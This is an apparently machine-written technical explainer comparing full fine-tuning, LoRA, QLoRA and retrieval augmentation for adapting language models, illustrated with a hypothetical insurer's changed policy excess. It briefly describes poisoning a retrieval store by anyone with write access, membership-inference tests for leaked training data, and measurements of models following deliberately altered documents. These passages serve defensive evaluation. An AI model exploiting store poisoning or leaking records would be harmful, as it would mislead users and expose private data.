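# Fine-tuning and retrieval augmentation: control, data exposure and predictability in deployed language models

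## How full fine-tuning, low-rank adapters, quantised adapters and retrieval work

Fine-tuning and retrieval augmentation are the two main ways of adapting a ready-made language model to an organisation's facts and tasks. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on the organisation's own examples, which changes the numbers inside the model. Retrieval augmentation does not change those numbers. For each question, a program searches the organisation's documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. Guruprakash and Krithika (2026), in *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, call retrieval "the default pattern for enterprise deployments" for questions about documents that the model's developer never trained on, though they give no figures for this.

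All of these methods start from a base model, which is the language model as its developer supplies it. Full fine-tuning may change every number in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small add-on, and quantised adaptation (QLoRA) trains the same add-on while storing the rest of the model in compressed form. Full fine-tuning spreads new information throughout the model, LoRA and QLoRA put it in a separate small file, and retrieval keeps it in a collection of documents. Where the information is kept affects how easily operators can change what the system tells people, what private data it can reveal, and how well tests predict its behaviour.

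### Weights and next-token prediction

A language model is a very large arithmetical function. It takes text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of Peru is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Lima". A program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, so an answer of two hundred words takes a few hundred rounds. Because the draw usually involves chance, the same input can produce different outputs on different runs, as Guruprakash and Krithika point out. This complicates any test of whether a change to the system has worked.

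The weights are the constants in that function. The model turns each token into a list of, say, 4,096 numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, which multiply it by large tables of weights called matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. A model with 8 billion weights, small by current standards, has a couple of hundred matrices of various sizes.

Training sets the values of the model's weights. A program feeds in a stretch of text, takes the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and calculates the loss, a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. The program then uses calculus to find a gradient for each weight, which is how much the loss would rise if that weight alone rose by a tiny amount. It moves each weight a small step in the opposite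 direction and goes on to the next batch of text. Leading models are trained this way on tens of trillions of tokens before anyone outside the developer uses them.

### Full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning runs the same procedure again, starting from the base weights and using a much smaller set of texts. The data usually come in pairs, a context x (a customer's question, for instance) and a target y (the answer that the organisation wants). Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the goal as maximising, over all pairs and all tokens of each answer, the sum of

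log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

which is the log-probability of each token of the wanted answer, given the question and the part of the answer that precedes it. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, to policy or to any fact in particular. An operator who wants the model to give a new answer writes examples that contain it and trains until the probability of those tokens rises.

In full fine-tuning, operators choose the training examples, but the gradients determine which weights change, and any weight in the model may shift a little. For a single matrix W, the result is W + ΔW, where ΔW contains as many free numbers as W. Training produces a second complete model, as large as the first. Hu and colleagues worked with GPT-3, a model of 175 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2020, and each fine-tuned copy took up 350 GB. Operators undo the training by restoring a saved copy of the earlier weights,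 because no simple operation removes one lesson from ΔW and leaves the others.

Training also needs far more memory than answering questions. Besides the weights, the program holds a gradient for each weight, and the usual optimiser, Adam, adds two running averages per weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the memory these averages take up as a key reason for LoRA. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the American AI company Thinking Machines, adds that training programs often store the gradients and averages at higher precision than the weights, so full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the same model.

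### Low-rank adaptation

Hu and colleagues started from a guess about ΔW. Earlier work had shown that fine-tuning succeeds even when training can move a model only within a small, randomly chosen subspace of its weights. They inferred that the useful part of the change might be simple in a precise sense, namely that it has low rank, and they built that restriction into the training. LoRA freezes W and learns two thin matrices instead:

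W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has 4,096 inputs and outputs and the rank r is 16, the matrix A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. The program multiplies an incoming list of 4,096 numbers by W, as before. It also multiplies the same list by A, which reduces it to 16 numbers, and then multiplies those by B, which expands them back to 4,096. It scales this second result by α/r and adds it to the first. The correction can therefore respond to only 16 independent patterns in the input and push the output in only 16 independent directions.

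At rank 16, A and B together hold 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% of the 16,777,216 in W, and doubling the rank doubles the combined size of A and B.

B starts as all zeros, so BA is zero and training begins from exactly the base model. The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and dividing it by the rank r keeps the best step size roughly the same across ranks. Thinking Machines used α = 32, which it describes as standard practice, and found that LoRA works best with steps about ten times as large as those of full fine-tuning.

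The trained A and B matrices are saved in a file called the adapter. Operators can keep this file separate and attach it when the model runs, so one server can hold a single base model and many adapters and apply a different one to each request. They can also merge the adapter into the model by computing W + (α/r)BA once and storing the sum. The merged model runs as fast as the original, and subtracting (α/r)BA recovers W, apart from rounding error. With a rank of 4 and adapters on only two kinds of matrix, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one adapted GPT-3 from 350 GB to 35 MB. They calculated that a hundred adapted versions would take up about 354 GB in total, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies.

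In 2021, Hu and colleagues put adapters only on the attention matrices, the part of each layer that relates tokens to one another. Many later users copied them, but practice has since changed. Thinking Machines tested this approach on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and found that adapters on attention alone, with 0.25 billion trained numbers, did worse than adapters on the other large matrices of each layer, with 0.24 billion. It recommends adapting every layer.

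An adapter's rank limits how much it can learn, and whether that limit matters depends on the training data. In the same experiments, with ranks from 1 to 512, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of instructions and worked reasoning problems. When the data exceeded an adapter's capacity, the loss still fell, but more slowly than with full fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning needs little capacity because the training program scores the model's own attempts as right or wrong instead of showing it correct ones, so each attempt supplies roughly one bit of information. Thinking Machines calculated that 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each supply at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters. Rank 1 proved sufficient in the experiments.

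Two sets of weights can reach the same loss on a test set in different ways, so equal loss doesn't show that two fine-tuning methods have changed a model in the same way. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that low-rank and full updates differ markedly in structure.

### Quantised adaptation

LoRA removes most of the gradients and running averages from memory, but the frozen base weights still take up 16 bits each. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) stores them in 4 bits each, which leaves only 16 possible values per weight.

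The method divides every matrix into blocks of 64 weights. For each block it records the largest magnitude, divides all 64 weights by it so that they fall between −1 and 1, and replaces each result with the nearest of 16 fixed levels. Suppose the largest magnitude in a block is 0.08 and one of the weights is 0.03. Dividing gives 0.375. The nearest level is 0.338, so the program stores the code for that level. When a calculation needs the weight, the program multiplies 0.338 by 0.08 and gets 0.027, which is about a tenth too low. The levels are closer together near zero than near the ends of the range because the weights of trained models roughly follow a bell curve and most of them are small. Dettmers and colleagues call this set of levels 4-bit NormalFloat, and it gave better results in their tests than evenly spaced 4-bit numbers.

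Storing the block maxima takes another 32 bits for every 64 weights, or half a bit per weight. Compressing the maxima as well reduces this to 0.127 bits per weight. Another technique moves the optimiser's data into the computer's ordinary memory whenever the graphics processor (GPU) runs short of memory.

The 4-bit codes are used only for storage. Whenever a forward or backward pass needs a weight matrix, the program converts its codes to 16-bit numbers before multiplying. Gradients pass through the frozen weights to reach A and B, and only A and B change. The adapter is therefore trained to correct a model with slightly rounded weights, so a team that later attaches it to the original 16-bit weights runs a slightly different model from the one it trained.

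Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned a model of 65 billion weights in under 48 GB of GPU memory, while ordinary 16-bit training needs more than 780 GB. They report no loss of performance compared with full fine-tuning, but the direct evidence for this comes from models of 7 billion weights or fewer, because fully fine-tuning the largest ones was not feasible. They also found that adapters must be applied to all the layers to match full fine-tuning. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) still uses the same formula and 4-bit format to adapt a language model to describing proteins.

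The 780 GB for 65 billion weights works out to 12 bytes per weight, so an 8-billion-weight model would need 96 GB. That figure depends on how the training program stores its extra numbers. Hu and colleagues needed 1.2 TB for GPT-3, about 7 bytes per weight, which would put the 8-billion-weight model at 55 GB. Thinking Machines counted 0.70 billion trained numbers in the adapters for Llama 3.1 8B at rank 256 with every layer adapted. At rank 16 there would be about 44 million, which would take about half a gigabyte at 12 bytes each.

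| Method | Numbers trained | Base weights in memory | Memory for training, before intermediate results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 8 billion | 16 GB | 55 to 96 GB |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 44 million | 16 GB | about 16.5 GB |
| QLoRA, rank 16 | 44 million | 4.1 to 5.8 GB | about 4.6 to 6.3 GB |
| Retrieval | none | 16 GB to run the model, less if compressed | none |

The lower QLoRA figure is calculated from the bit count, and the higher one scales up a measurement by Dettmers and colleagues, whose 7-billion-parameter model took 5,048 MB in its 4-bit form. Training also needs memory for intermediate results, which grows with the length of the texts and the number of texts in a batch. On that model, intermediate results took 567 MB for a single text, or 18 MB when the program recomputed them as needed instead of storing them. In practice, full fine-tuning of even a small model requires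 a server with several GPUs or one very large GPU, while QLoRA can run on a good desktop machine.

### Retrieval augmentation

In *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques*, Igbekele and Daramola (2026) describe retrieval augmentation, or RAG, as having two components, a retriever and a generator. The generator is the language model, and the retriever searches a store, the indexed collection of documents that the operators maintain.

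Operators prepare the store in advance. A program splits each document into passages, because whole documents are too long and cover too many topics to match well against a short question. OpenAI's developer reference page *Vector Stores* gives a default passage length of 800 tokens, with an overlap of 400 between neighbours. A booklet of 10,000 tokens then yields 24 passages, and all of its text except the first and last 400 tokens appears in two of them. The overlap makes it less likely that a rule will be separated from its exception.

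A second, smaller neural network, the embedding model, converts each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The store keeps each embedding with its passage. With 256 numbers per passage, one of the settings in OpenAI's *file search* documentation, the embeddings of 100,000 passages take up about 100 MB.

When a question arrives, the same kind of network converts it into an embedding of equal length, and the search program scores every passage against it. A common score is the inner product, which multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds the results. With embeddings of only two numbers, a question at (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.74 against a passage at (0.8, 0.2) and 0.18 against one at (0.1, 0.9). The program then takes the k highest-scoring passages, perhaps five or ten, in a step called top-k search. This search can find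 a passage that shares few or no words with the question. For example, a customer who writes "my pipe burst" can get the clause on escape of water.

The program then combines the operator's standing instructions, the passages and the question into one input, and the language model continues that text token by token as it would any other. The model's weights don't change, so it does not retain the passages for the next question. Operators pay for the extra input with every question. Five passages of 800 tokens, for example, add 4,000 tokens.

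Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and joined the question to one retrieved passage at a time. The system computed the probabilities of an answer under each passage and averaged them, giving more weight to passages with higher search scores. They also trained the generator and the part of the retriever that embeds questions, so their RAG was partly fine-tuning. Most current systems leave out that training and place all the retrieved passages in a single input, and RAG here means only this later form. An operator can also combine the methods by attaching an adapter to a model that reads from a store.

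Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, built one index from each year's Wikipedia, and asked their system who held each office. With the index that matched the year in question, it named the right person in 70% of cases for 2016 and 68% for 2018. With the wrong year's index, it did so in 12% and 4%. Swapping the index changed the answers without any retraining, though about three in ten were wrong even with the right index. The weights still contribute, since on a standard set of search-engine questions the system was right in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer.

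Their comparisons also explain why products now run keyword and embedding searches side by side. On the same search-engine questions, the trained embedding search led to 44.0% correct answers, against 31.8% for a classic keyword method that counts shared words. On a task of checking claims, many of which depend on the name of a person or place, the keyword method did slightly better, at 75.1% to 74.5%. According to OpenAI's documentation, its file search tool rewrites the user's question, splits complicated questions into several searches, runs keyword and embedding search together, and re-sorts the results before any passage reaches the model. Any of these stages can lose a relevant passage.

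### Controllability, exposure and predictability

A hypothetical insurer runs an assistant for its customers and call-centre staff. On 1 March, it raises the excess on its home policy (the part of a claim that the customer must pay first) from 250 pounds to 400 pounds. The excess on its travel policy stays at 250 pounds. In the same month, a former customer asks the insurer to erase her record, which contains her address and notes on a burglary claim, and the insurer must comply. The old excess and the customer's record may have entered the assistant through training examples or through a retrieval store.

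**Controllability** is how far operators can make an intended change take effect, confine it to its target, and undo it. To measure the effect, the insurer can ask a hundred differently worded questions about the home excess and count the answers that give 400 pounds. To measure confinement, it needs a second set of questions that the change should not affect, on the travel excess, the claims procedure or the assistant's willingness to refuse improper requests. It asks these before and after the change, and any answer that differs in substance is a side effect, meaning an unintended change in behaviour. To measure reversal, the insurer undoes the change, repeats both sets, and checks how closely the answers return to the originals and how many hours that took. Since answers vary by chance, it should first run the unchanged system twice and see how much the two runs differ.

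**Exposure** is the chance that someone using the system learns private data, or learns that the operator used certain data. A measurement of exposure means little unless it specifies what that person already knows, how many questions they may ask, and whether they see only the text of answers or the probabilities as well. In one test, the insurer plants fictitious customer records among the real ones, lets a tester ask a thousand questions, and counts how many planted records appear in the answers. Another test is membership inference, in which the tester guesses from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. If the insurer used exactly half of the records tested, the tester learns nothing by this method unless they beat the 50% accuracy expected from chance. A tester who gets 70% right has learned something about which records were used, even if the model never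 printed a line of any record.

**Predictability** is how closely a system's behaviour after release matches its results in tests before release. Suppose an assistant answers 96% of test questions correctly before release. If graders who sample its real conversations a month later find 95% of answers correct, the test was a good guide, but if they find 80%, it was a poor one. With a thousand graded answers in each sample, a one-point gap is within sampling error. Predictability is separate from quality, so an assistant that gets 30% of its answers wrong both before and after release is perfectly predictable despite being inaccurate.

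A system can do well on one of the three properties and poorly on another. A model with fixed weights and no store may behave in service as it did in testing, but the insurer cannot add the new excess of 400 pounds without another round of training. With a store that every user can search, a clerk can correct one line and the next answer can give the new excess, but the same search can show the burglary notes to a stranger. The store may also make the system less predictable, because test results from before an edit may no longer hold after it.

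## Can training teach a model the intended facts and behaviour?

An operator chooses the examples used in fine-tuning, but this gives direct control only if the model also applies what it learns to questions the examples don't cover. Most models can learn their training examples almost perfectly, but how far they generalize depends on whether the operator is teaching a fact, a format or a skill.

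An example of a fact is that the home insurance excess is 400 pounds. A format is a regular way of answering, such as two short sentences followed by a claim number, and includes tone. A skill is a procedure the model can apply to inputs it has never seen, such as sorting customers' messages into claims, complaints and renewals. A thousand training examples in the same format show the model that format a thousand times, whatever they are about. If each example gives the excess for a different policy, the model sees each policy's excess only once.

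Researchers also set different standards for knowing a fact. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) treats a fact as a question and its answer, and counts the fact as known if the model answers correctly. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) require the model to answer questions about the fact accurately and consistently, and to tell true statements about it from false ones. An assistant for customers has to meet this stricter standard, because customers don't phrase their questions the way they appear in the training file.

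### Fine-tuning against retrieval on new facts

Ovadia and colleagues collected Wikipedia passages about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after their three models' training data ended. GPT-4 wrote 910 multiple-choice questions from the passages, with four options each, and the researchers checked them by hand. They then supplied the passages to the models through either retrieval or unsupervised fine-tuning, which continues training on raw text without questions or answers.

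Retrieval raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 48.1% to 87.5%, while fine-tuning raised it only to 50.4%. Fine-tuning lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy to 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The test somewhat favoured retrieval, since each question came from a single passage in the retrieval store.

These were small models from 2023. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, used models of the same size and generation, so their results don't show how newer ones would do. They used harder questions, more than 10,000 about events of 2024, which were multi-hop (each required several pieces of information). They also added supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on questions paired with their answers.

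| Questions | Model | Base model | Retrieval | Unsupervised fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues, events of 2023 | Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 87.5% | 50.4% | not tested |
| | Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 58.5% | 21.9% | not tested |
| | Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 87.6% | 51.1% | not tested |
| Yang and colleagues, events of 2024 | Mistral 7B | 27.6% | 65.4% | 32.0% | 81.3% |
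| | Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 67.2% | 32.9% | 83.2% |
| | Llama 2 7B Instruct | 32.6% | 75.3% | 39.2% | 88.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning beat retrieval by 13 to 16 points, but this is weak evidence that the models learned the year's events. Two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4, each wrote questions from the same short passages. Yang and colleagues trained on DeepSeek-R1's questions and tested on GPT-4's, so some test questions may have nearly repeated training questions.

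The trained models also used an added component to choose among the four options instead of writing answers. Such a component can learn patterns in how the questions were written (perhaps the right option tends to be the longest) without any knowledge of the events. On an older set of science questions, whose facts the models may partly have met before, supervised training produced similar scores of 78% to 87%, as one would expect if much of the gain came from learning the type of question. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training can mix up learning facts with learning the pattern of a task. A test on events left out of the training questions would show which of these the models had learned.

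Multiple choice is also easier than answering a customer's question, because the right answer is among the options. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that the ability to recognise a fact and the ability to recall it emerge at different points in training. A model that picks "400 pounds" from a list may still fail to give that figure when there is no list.

### New and changed facts in commercial services

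Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *FineTuneBench*, asked for written answers instead. They used the fine-tuning services that OpenAI and Google sold at the time, with default settings apart from the number of passes through the data. The new facts came from September 2024 news stories and from descriptions of 25 invented people with random weights, jobs and home towns. The changed facts were revised medical guidelines and made-up new names for functions in Scikit-Learn, a popular programming library. After training, they asked the models the training questions word for word, then modified versions. The OpenAI models scored as follows.

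| Facts | Question after training | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New: news | Repeated | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Rephrased | 98% | 66% | 56% |
| New: invented people | Repeated | 100% | 99% | 91% |
| | Rephrased | 89% | 35% | 19% |
| Changed: medical guidelines | Repeated | 96% | 60% | 72% |
| | Applied to a patient | 54% | 36% | 30% |
| Changed: function names | Repeated | 100% | 100% | 94% |
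| | Used in a line of code | 18% | 6% | 6% |

An operator who tested only the repeated questions would think training had worked in nearly every case. Each score is also the best that the model reached at any length of training, so an operator who must choose the length in advance could easily get a lower one.

The benchmark's averages are lower, at 37% for new facts and 19% for changed ones, because they include two Gemini 1.5 models that learned almost nothing, scoring at most 6% on repeated questions about new facts. Without those models, the averages are about 60% and 25%. Wu and colleagues suspect that Google's tuning method was too weak to overcome the models' tendency to refuse questions about unfamiliar people. OpenAI did not disclose whether its service used low-rank adapters, so customers could not know which kind of fine-tuning they were buying.

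The individual failures are more worrying than the averages. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a guideline that raised the age for routine vaccination against RSV, a respiratory virus, from 60 to 75 for adults without other illnesses. The model gave 75 when asked for the threshold, but it recommended the vaccine for a healthy woman of 72 on the grounds that adults of 60 and over should have it. In another case, the model gave a fictional person's weight as 189 pounds and then answered that the person did not weigh more than 150.

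Training can also make a model repeat a learned answer where it doesn't apply. A model that had learned the temperature at a baseball game on 8 September 2024 still answered 103 degrees when the researchers changed the date to 2030. The three OpenAI models handled such date changes correctly only 4% to 10% of the time. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible reason, citing earlier work which found that training on new facts makes the trained answers more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

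GPT-4o mini, the smallest of OpenAI's current models at the time, generalised best on all four sets of facts, so moving to a larger model did not solve the problem. These models are now old, and newer ones may learn better. But *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in Llama 2, an open model. After training on new question-and-answer pairs, Llama 2 answered the test questions that most resembled its training questions.

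### Why a trained fact stays tied to its wording

Training teaches a model to predict each token from the text before it. Training on the sentence "The excess on the home policy is 400 pounds" therefore makes "400" more probable after "The excess on the home policy is", but it does not directly make "home" more probable after "The policy with an excess of 400 pounds is the".

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. In their best-known example, retold in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Berglund and colleagues also trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) reports that, when given the description, the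 trained model was no more likely to produce the right name than random words.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traced reversal failures to word order. It tested models on artificial relations that could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data, and found that they could handle inverse relations, such as "mother of" and "child of". Training on both word orders made forward and backward accuracy nearly identical. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, had already improved results on reversal tasks by training on every text forwards and backwards, with names kept intact.

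In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash facts about the invented celebrities, either as 3,600 training examples or as one long input. The model had four names to choose from, so guessing would score 25%. The trained model scored near zero on reversals because it always chose names that had appeared as answers in training. With the same examples in its input instead, the model was almost perfect.

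The gap was narrower in other tests. Lampinen and colleagues built an artificial world of 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, and described it in 2,200 short articles. Fine-tuning alone managed some reversals, probably because other sentences gave the model another way to reach the answer. Putting the text in the input still worked better, even on plain rephrasings of trained facts. Both methods struggled when the articles gave only one fact about a category and the question required an inference from it. The researchers put whole sets of documents, or large samples of them, in the input, so their figures don't include errors from a search program missing the relevant passage.

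Operators can close much of the gap with more training data. In tests by Ovadia and colleagues, training on ten paraphrases of each passage raised fine-tuned Mistral's accuracy from 50.4% to 58.8%, still far below retrieval. Accuracy rose with the number of paraphrases for all three models. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write rephrasings, reversals and inferences that linked one document to others. Training on this larger set often matched or beat placing the original documents in the input. So fine-tuning can teach facts that generalise, but their consequences have to be generated beforehand. Someone should also check each generated sentence, since training would put wrong inferences into the weights along with the right ones.

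### False answers after training on unfamiliar facts

Learning new facts through fine-tuning can make a model less accurate about facts it already knew. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on mixtures of facts it already knew and facts it didn't. The model learned the unfamiliar facts slowly, and as it learned them, it gave more false answers to questions it had previously got right. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, but the model had not yet learned most of the new facts.

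Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, open models with up to 8 billion weights. They trained the models on 8,000 known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, and held out other known facts for testing. Within one or two passes through the training data, the smallest Qwen model learned how to answer this type of question, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. That accuracy fell to 78% as the model began to learn the unknown facts. With training on known facts alone, it stayed at about 96%, which shows that the unknown facts caused the drop, rather than fine-tuning itself.

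*How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which shares an author with the paper above, reports a similar pattern from a different experiment. Training on new individuals quickly degraded a model's knowledge of old ones, while it learned about the new ones slowly. Mixing old facts back into the training data only partly helped.

Kaplan and colleagues traced most of the harm to resemblance between new and old subjects. They invented city-like names, such as "Bergadena", and trained a model to place them in real countries. Once it had learned that Bergadena was in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities like Milan. Random codes in place of the names did almost no harm. With a million new facts, city-like names cost 39 points of accuracy on real places, and random codes cost at most 4. Their simplified mathematical account of one training step is:

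change in an old fact's score = step size × effect of the new answer × overlap between the two subjects

Overlap means the similarity between the model's internal numbers for the two names. If it is zero, learning the new fact does not affect the old one. The researchers describe this account as qualitative, but its predicted ranking of the cases was correct. At 10,000 facts, the loss rose from 2.1 points to 10.3 as the invented names became more similar to real ones.

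LoRA did not solve the problem. At every rank that Kaplan and colleagues tried, accuracy on the held-out facts ended between 78% and 84%. Penalising the model for drifting from an earlier copy's answers worked much better. It reduced the drop in accuracy from about 15 points to 2 and barely affected how well the model learned the new facts. An organisation that runs its own training can add this penalty, but customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service in 2024 could not, because the service let them set only the step size, the batch size and the number of passes over the data.

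### Formats, classification and specialised skills

The findings so far arguably concern fine-tuning's weakest use, which is memorising material such as a rulebook. Many operators instead train a model to answer in a set style or sort documents into categories, and the experiments support that use.

Kaplan and colleagues found that a model can learn the format of answers while learning almost no new facts. When they trained only the attention matrices, the model scored 94.6% on the known facts used in training and 93.1% on known facts held out of training, which shows that it had learned how to answer the questions. But it learned only 1% of the unknown facts. This adds to the doubts about what the supervised models of Yang and colleagues learned, because their adapters also changed only attention matrices, although the models and questions were different.

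In a more realistic test from the same paper, researchers trained the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with good responses. A larger language model judged the answers and preferred 38.8% of them before training, 50.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 47.2% after training that changed only the attention matrices. Factual accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.9 points with attention-only training. The judge's preferences reflect style as well as substance, and a 1.5-billion-weight model has plenty of room to improve, so a strong current model might gain far less.

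Fine-tuning can teach a model to choose well from a fixed set of options, which makes it suitable for classification but also inflates its scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge. If Yang and colleagues mostly taught their models to pick options well, their training failed as a way to teach the events of 2024 but would still be useful for building a reliable classifier. An insurer that routes thousands of messages a day into a dozen categories has many examples of the same few decisions, and it can count the model's errors on messages kept out of training.

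The evidence on skills is more mixed. In the reinforcement-learning experiments by Thinking Machines, even the smallest adapters were enough for a model to learn from mathematics problems. In a preliminary experiment, Lampinen and colleagues taught a model an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions and tested it on combinations of rules that were not in the examples. Putting examples in the input worked better than fine-tuning, especially when there were few, and extra generated examples again improved the fine-tuned model. Training therefore looks most promising for a skill when the operator has plenty of varied examples, or a program that can check the model's own attempts.

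### The changed excess

The insurer's 400-pound excess is a changed fact, so the closest comparison is the revised medical guidelines, which GPT-4o mini applied correctly to 54% of patients. That figure may overstate what training achieved, because the Gemini models learned little and still got 16% and 22%. At a 54% success rate, the insurer's assistant would answer 46 of its hundred differently worded questions incorrectly. The comparison is loose, but it shows why testing only "What is the excess on my home policy?" isn't enough.

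A better test is a customer with a repair bill of 380 pounds who asks whether to claim. Under the old excess the insurer would pay 130 pounds, and under the new one it pays nothing. A model that correctly gives the new excess as 400 pounds could still apply the old 250, just as GPT-4o stated the new vaccination age but applied the old one. If losses before 1 March keep the old excess, the assistant must also still use 250 pounds for a burst pipe in February. The results on changed dates are not encouraging.

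The travel policy needs checking too. Its excess is still 250 pounds, and a sentence about it shares nearly every word with the new training examples. If what Kaplan and colleagues found for cities also holds for insurance policies, which they did not test, side effects are most likely here.

An insurer that wanted to train the new excess into the model would need examples in many wordings and in both orders, worked claims between 250 and 400 pounds, dates on either side of 1 March, and reminders that travel cover has not changed. It would have to revise the whole set at the next price review. Putting the current policy page in the model's input is simpler, although models sometimes overlook or contradict what they are given.

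The insurer can still fine-tune for tone, but its training examples should include the relevant policy page in the input, so that the model learns to take the figure from the page. Training on polite answers that state "250 pounds" without the page would teach the model the old excess again.

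## Does a model follow the documents it is given?

The main argument for retrieval is that operators can change the answers immediately by editing the store, without a training run. Retrieval also beat training on raw text by a wide margin in tests by Ovadia and colleagues.

The argument's four premises are that the search finds the right passage, that the model follows that passage over what it learned in training, that the answer adds nothing the passage doesn't support, and that only authorised people can write to the store.

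Failures of these premises compound. Suppose the search finds the edited passage for 90% of questions and the model follows it in 90% of those cases. The edit then determines 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of answers. If one in ten of those answers also contains an invented detail, only 73% are entirely correct. A perfect search would raise the 81% only to 90%. The other answers aren't all wrong, because the model may decline to answer. But if a fact changed last week, the model can have learned at most the old value in training.

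The premise about authorised people depends on permissions, because anyone who can add documents to the store can change what the system tells people. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts 42 studies of attacks on a store's contents and 4 of defences for those contents.

### Finding and reading the right passage

Search programs sometimes fail in ways nobody can explain afterwards. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026), which used questions about AI policy, describes a question that listed several documents by name. The search ranked a passage from a Utah bill first, although the bill was not on the list. The researchers suspected that the length of the question or a misleading similarity in wording had caused the error, but they couldn't tell which.

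Many newer systems let the model run its own searches. The model sees a short extract from each result, called a snippet, and decides whether to open the full page. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested seven such configurations. One, Luna, answered from snippets alone in 53.6% of its attempts. Across all seven, answers from snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model had opened a page and cited it. For sports questions put to open models, the figures were 20.2% and 2.1%. The models chose which pages to open, so the questions in the two groups may have differed in difficulty. Search still raised accuracy on checking claims by 27 to 42 points in every configuration.

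A wrong answer doesn't show whether the search or the model failed. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a comparison of commercial products, examined the text retrieved for one product's failures in a pilot test. In a third of these failures, the text contained the correct answer, but the system either declined to answer or answered incorrectly. In the rest, the search had presumably missed the correct answer.

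Operators can give the model more passages to make it more likely that the right one is included, but long inputs cause errors of their own. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) asked models about things that did not exist in the documents. As the input grew, most of the models invented more answers. GLM-4.6's share of invented answers rose from 10.2% to 78.6%, though Qwen3-Next-80B's fell from 40.9% at 32,000 tokens to 15.2% at 200,000. An operator would have to test its own model at the input length it plans to use.

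### When a passage contradicts the model's training

A knowledge conflict occurs when a retrieved passage contradicts what the model learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists two related problems. Retrieved passages can contradict each other, and the model's own knowledge can be inconsistent, so that its answer changes with the wording of the question. The insurer could have all three problems at once. The model may have learned the 250-pound excess from the insurer's public website, the store may hold both the old page and the new one, and the training data may include web pages from several years with different figures.

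In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou, who also tested the commercial fine-tuning services, measured what models do in a knowledge conflict. They wrote 1,294 questions on drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, and recorded each model's answers without any document. They then supplied a document containing either the correct answer or an altered one. For most numerical answers, the alterations ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times it.

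| Model | Followed a wrong document when its own answer was right | Followed a right document when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 86.0% |
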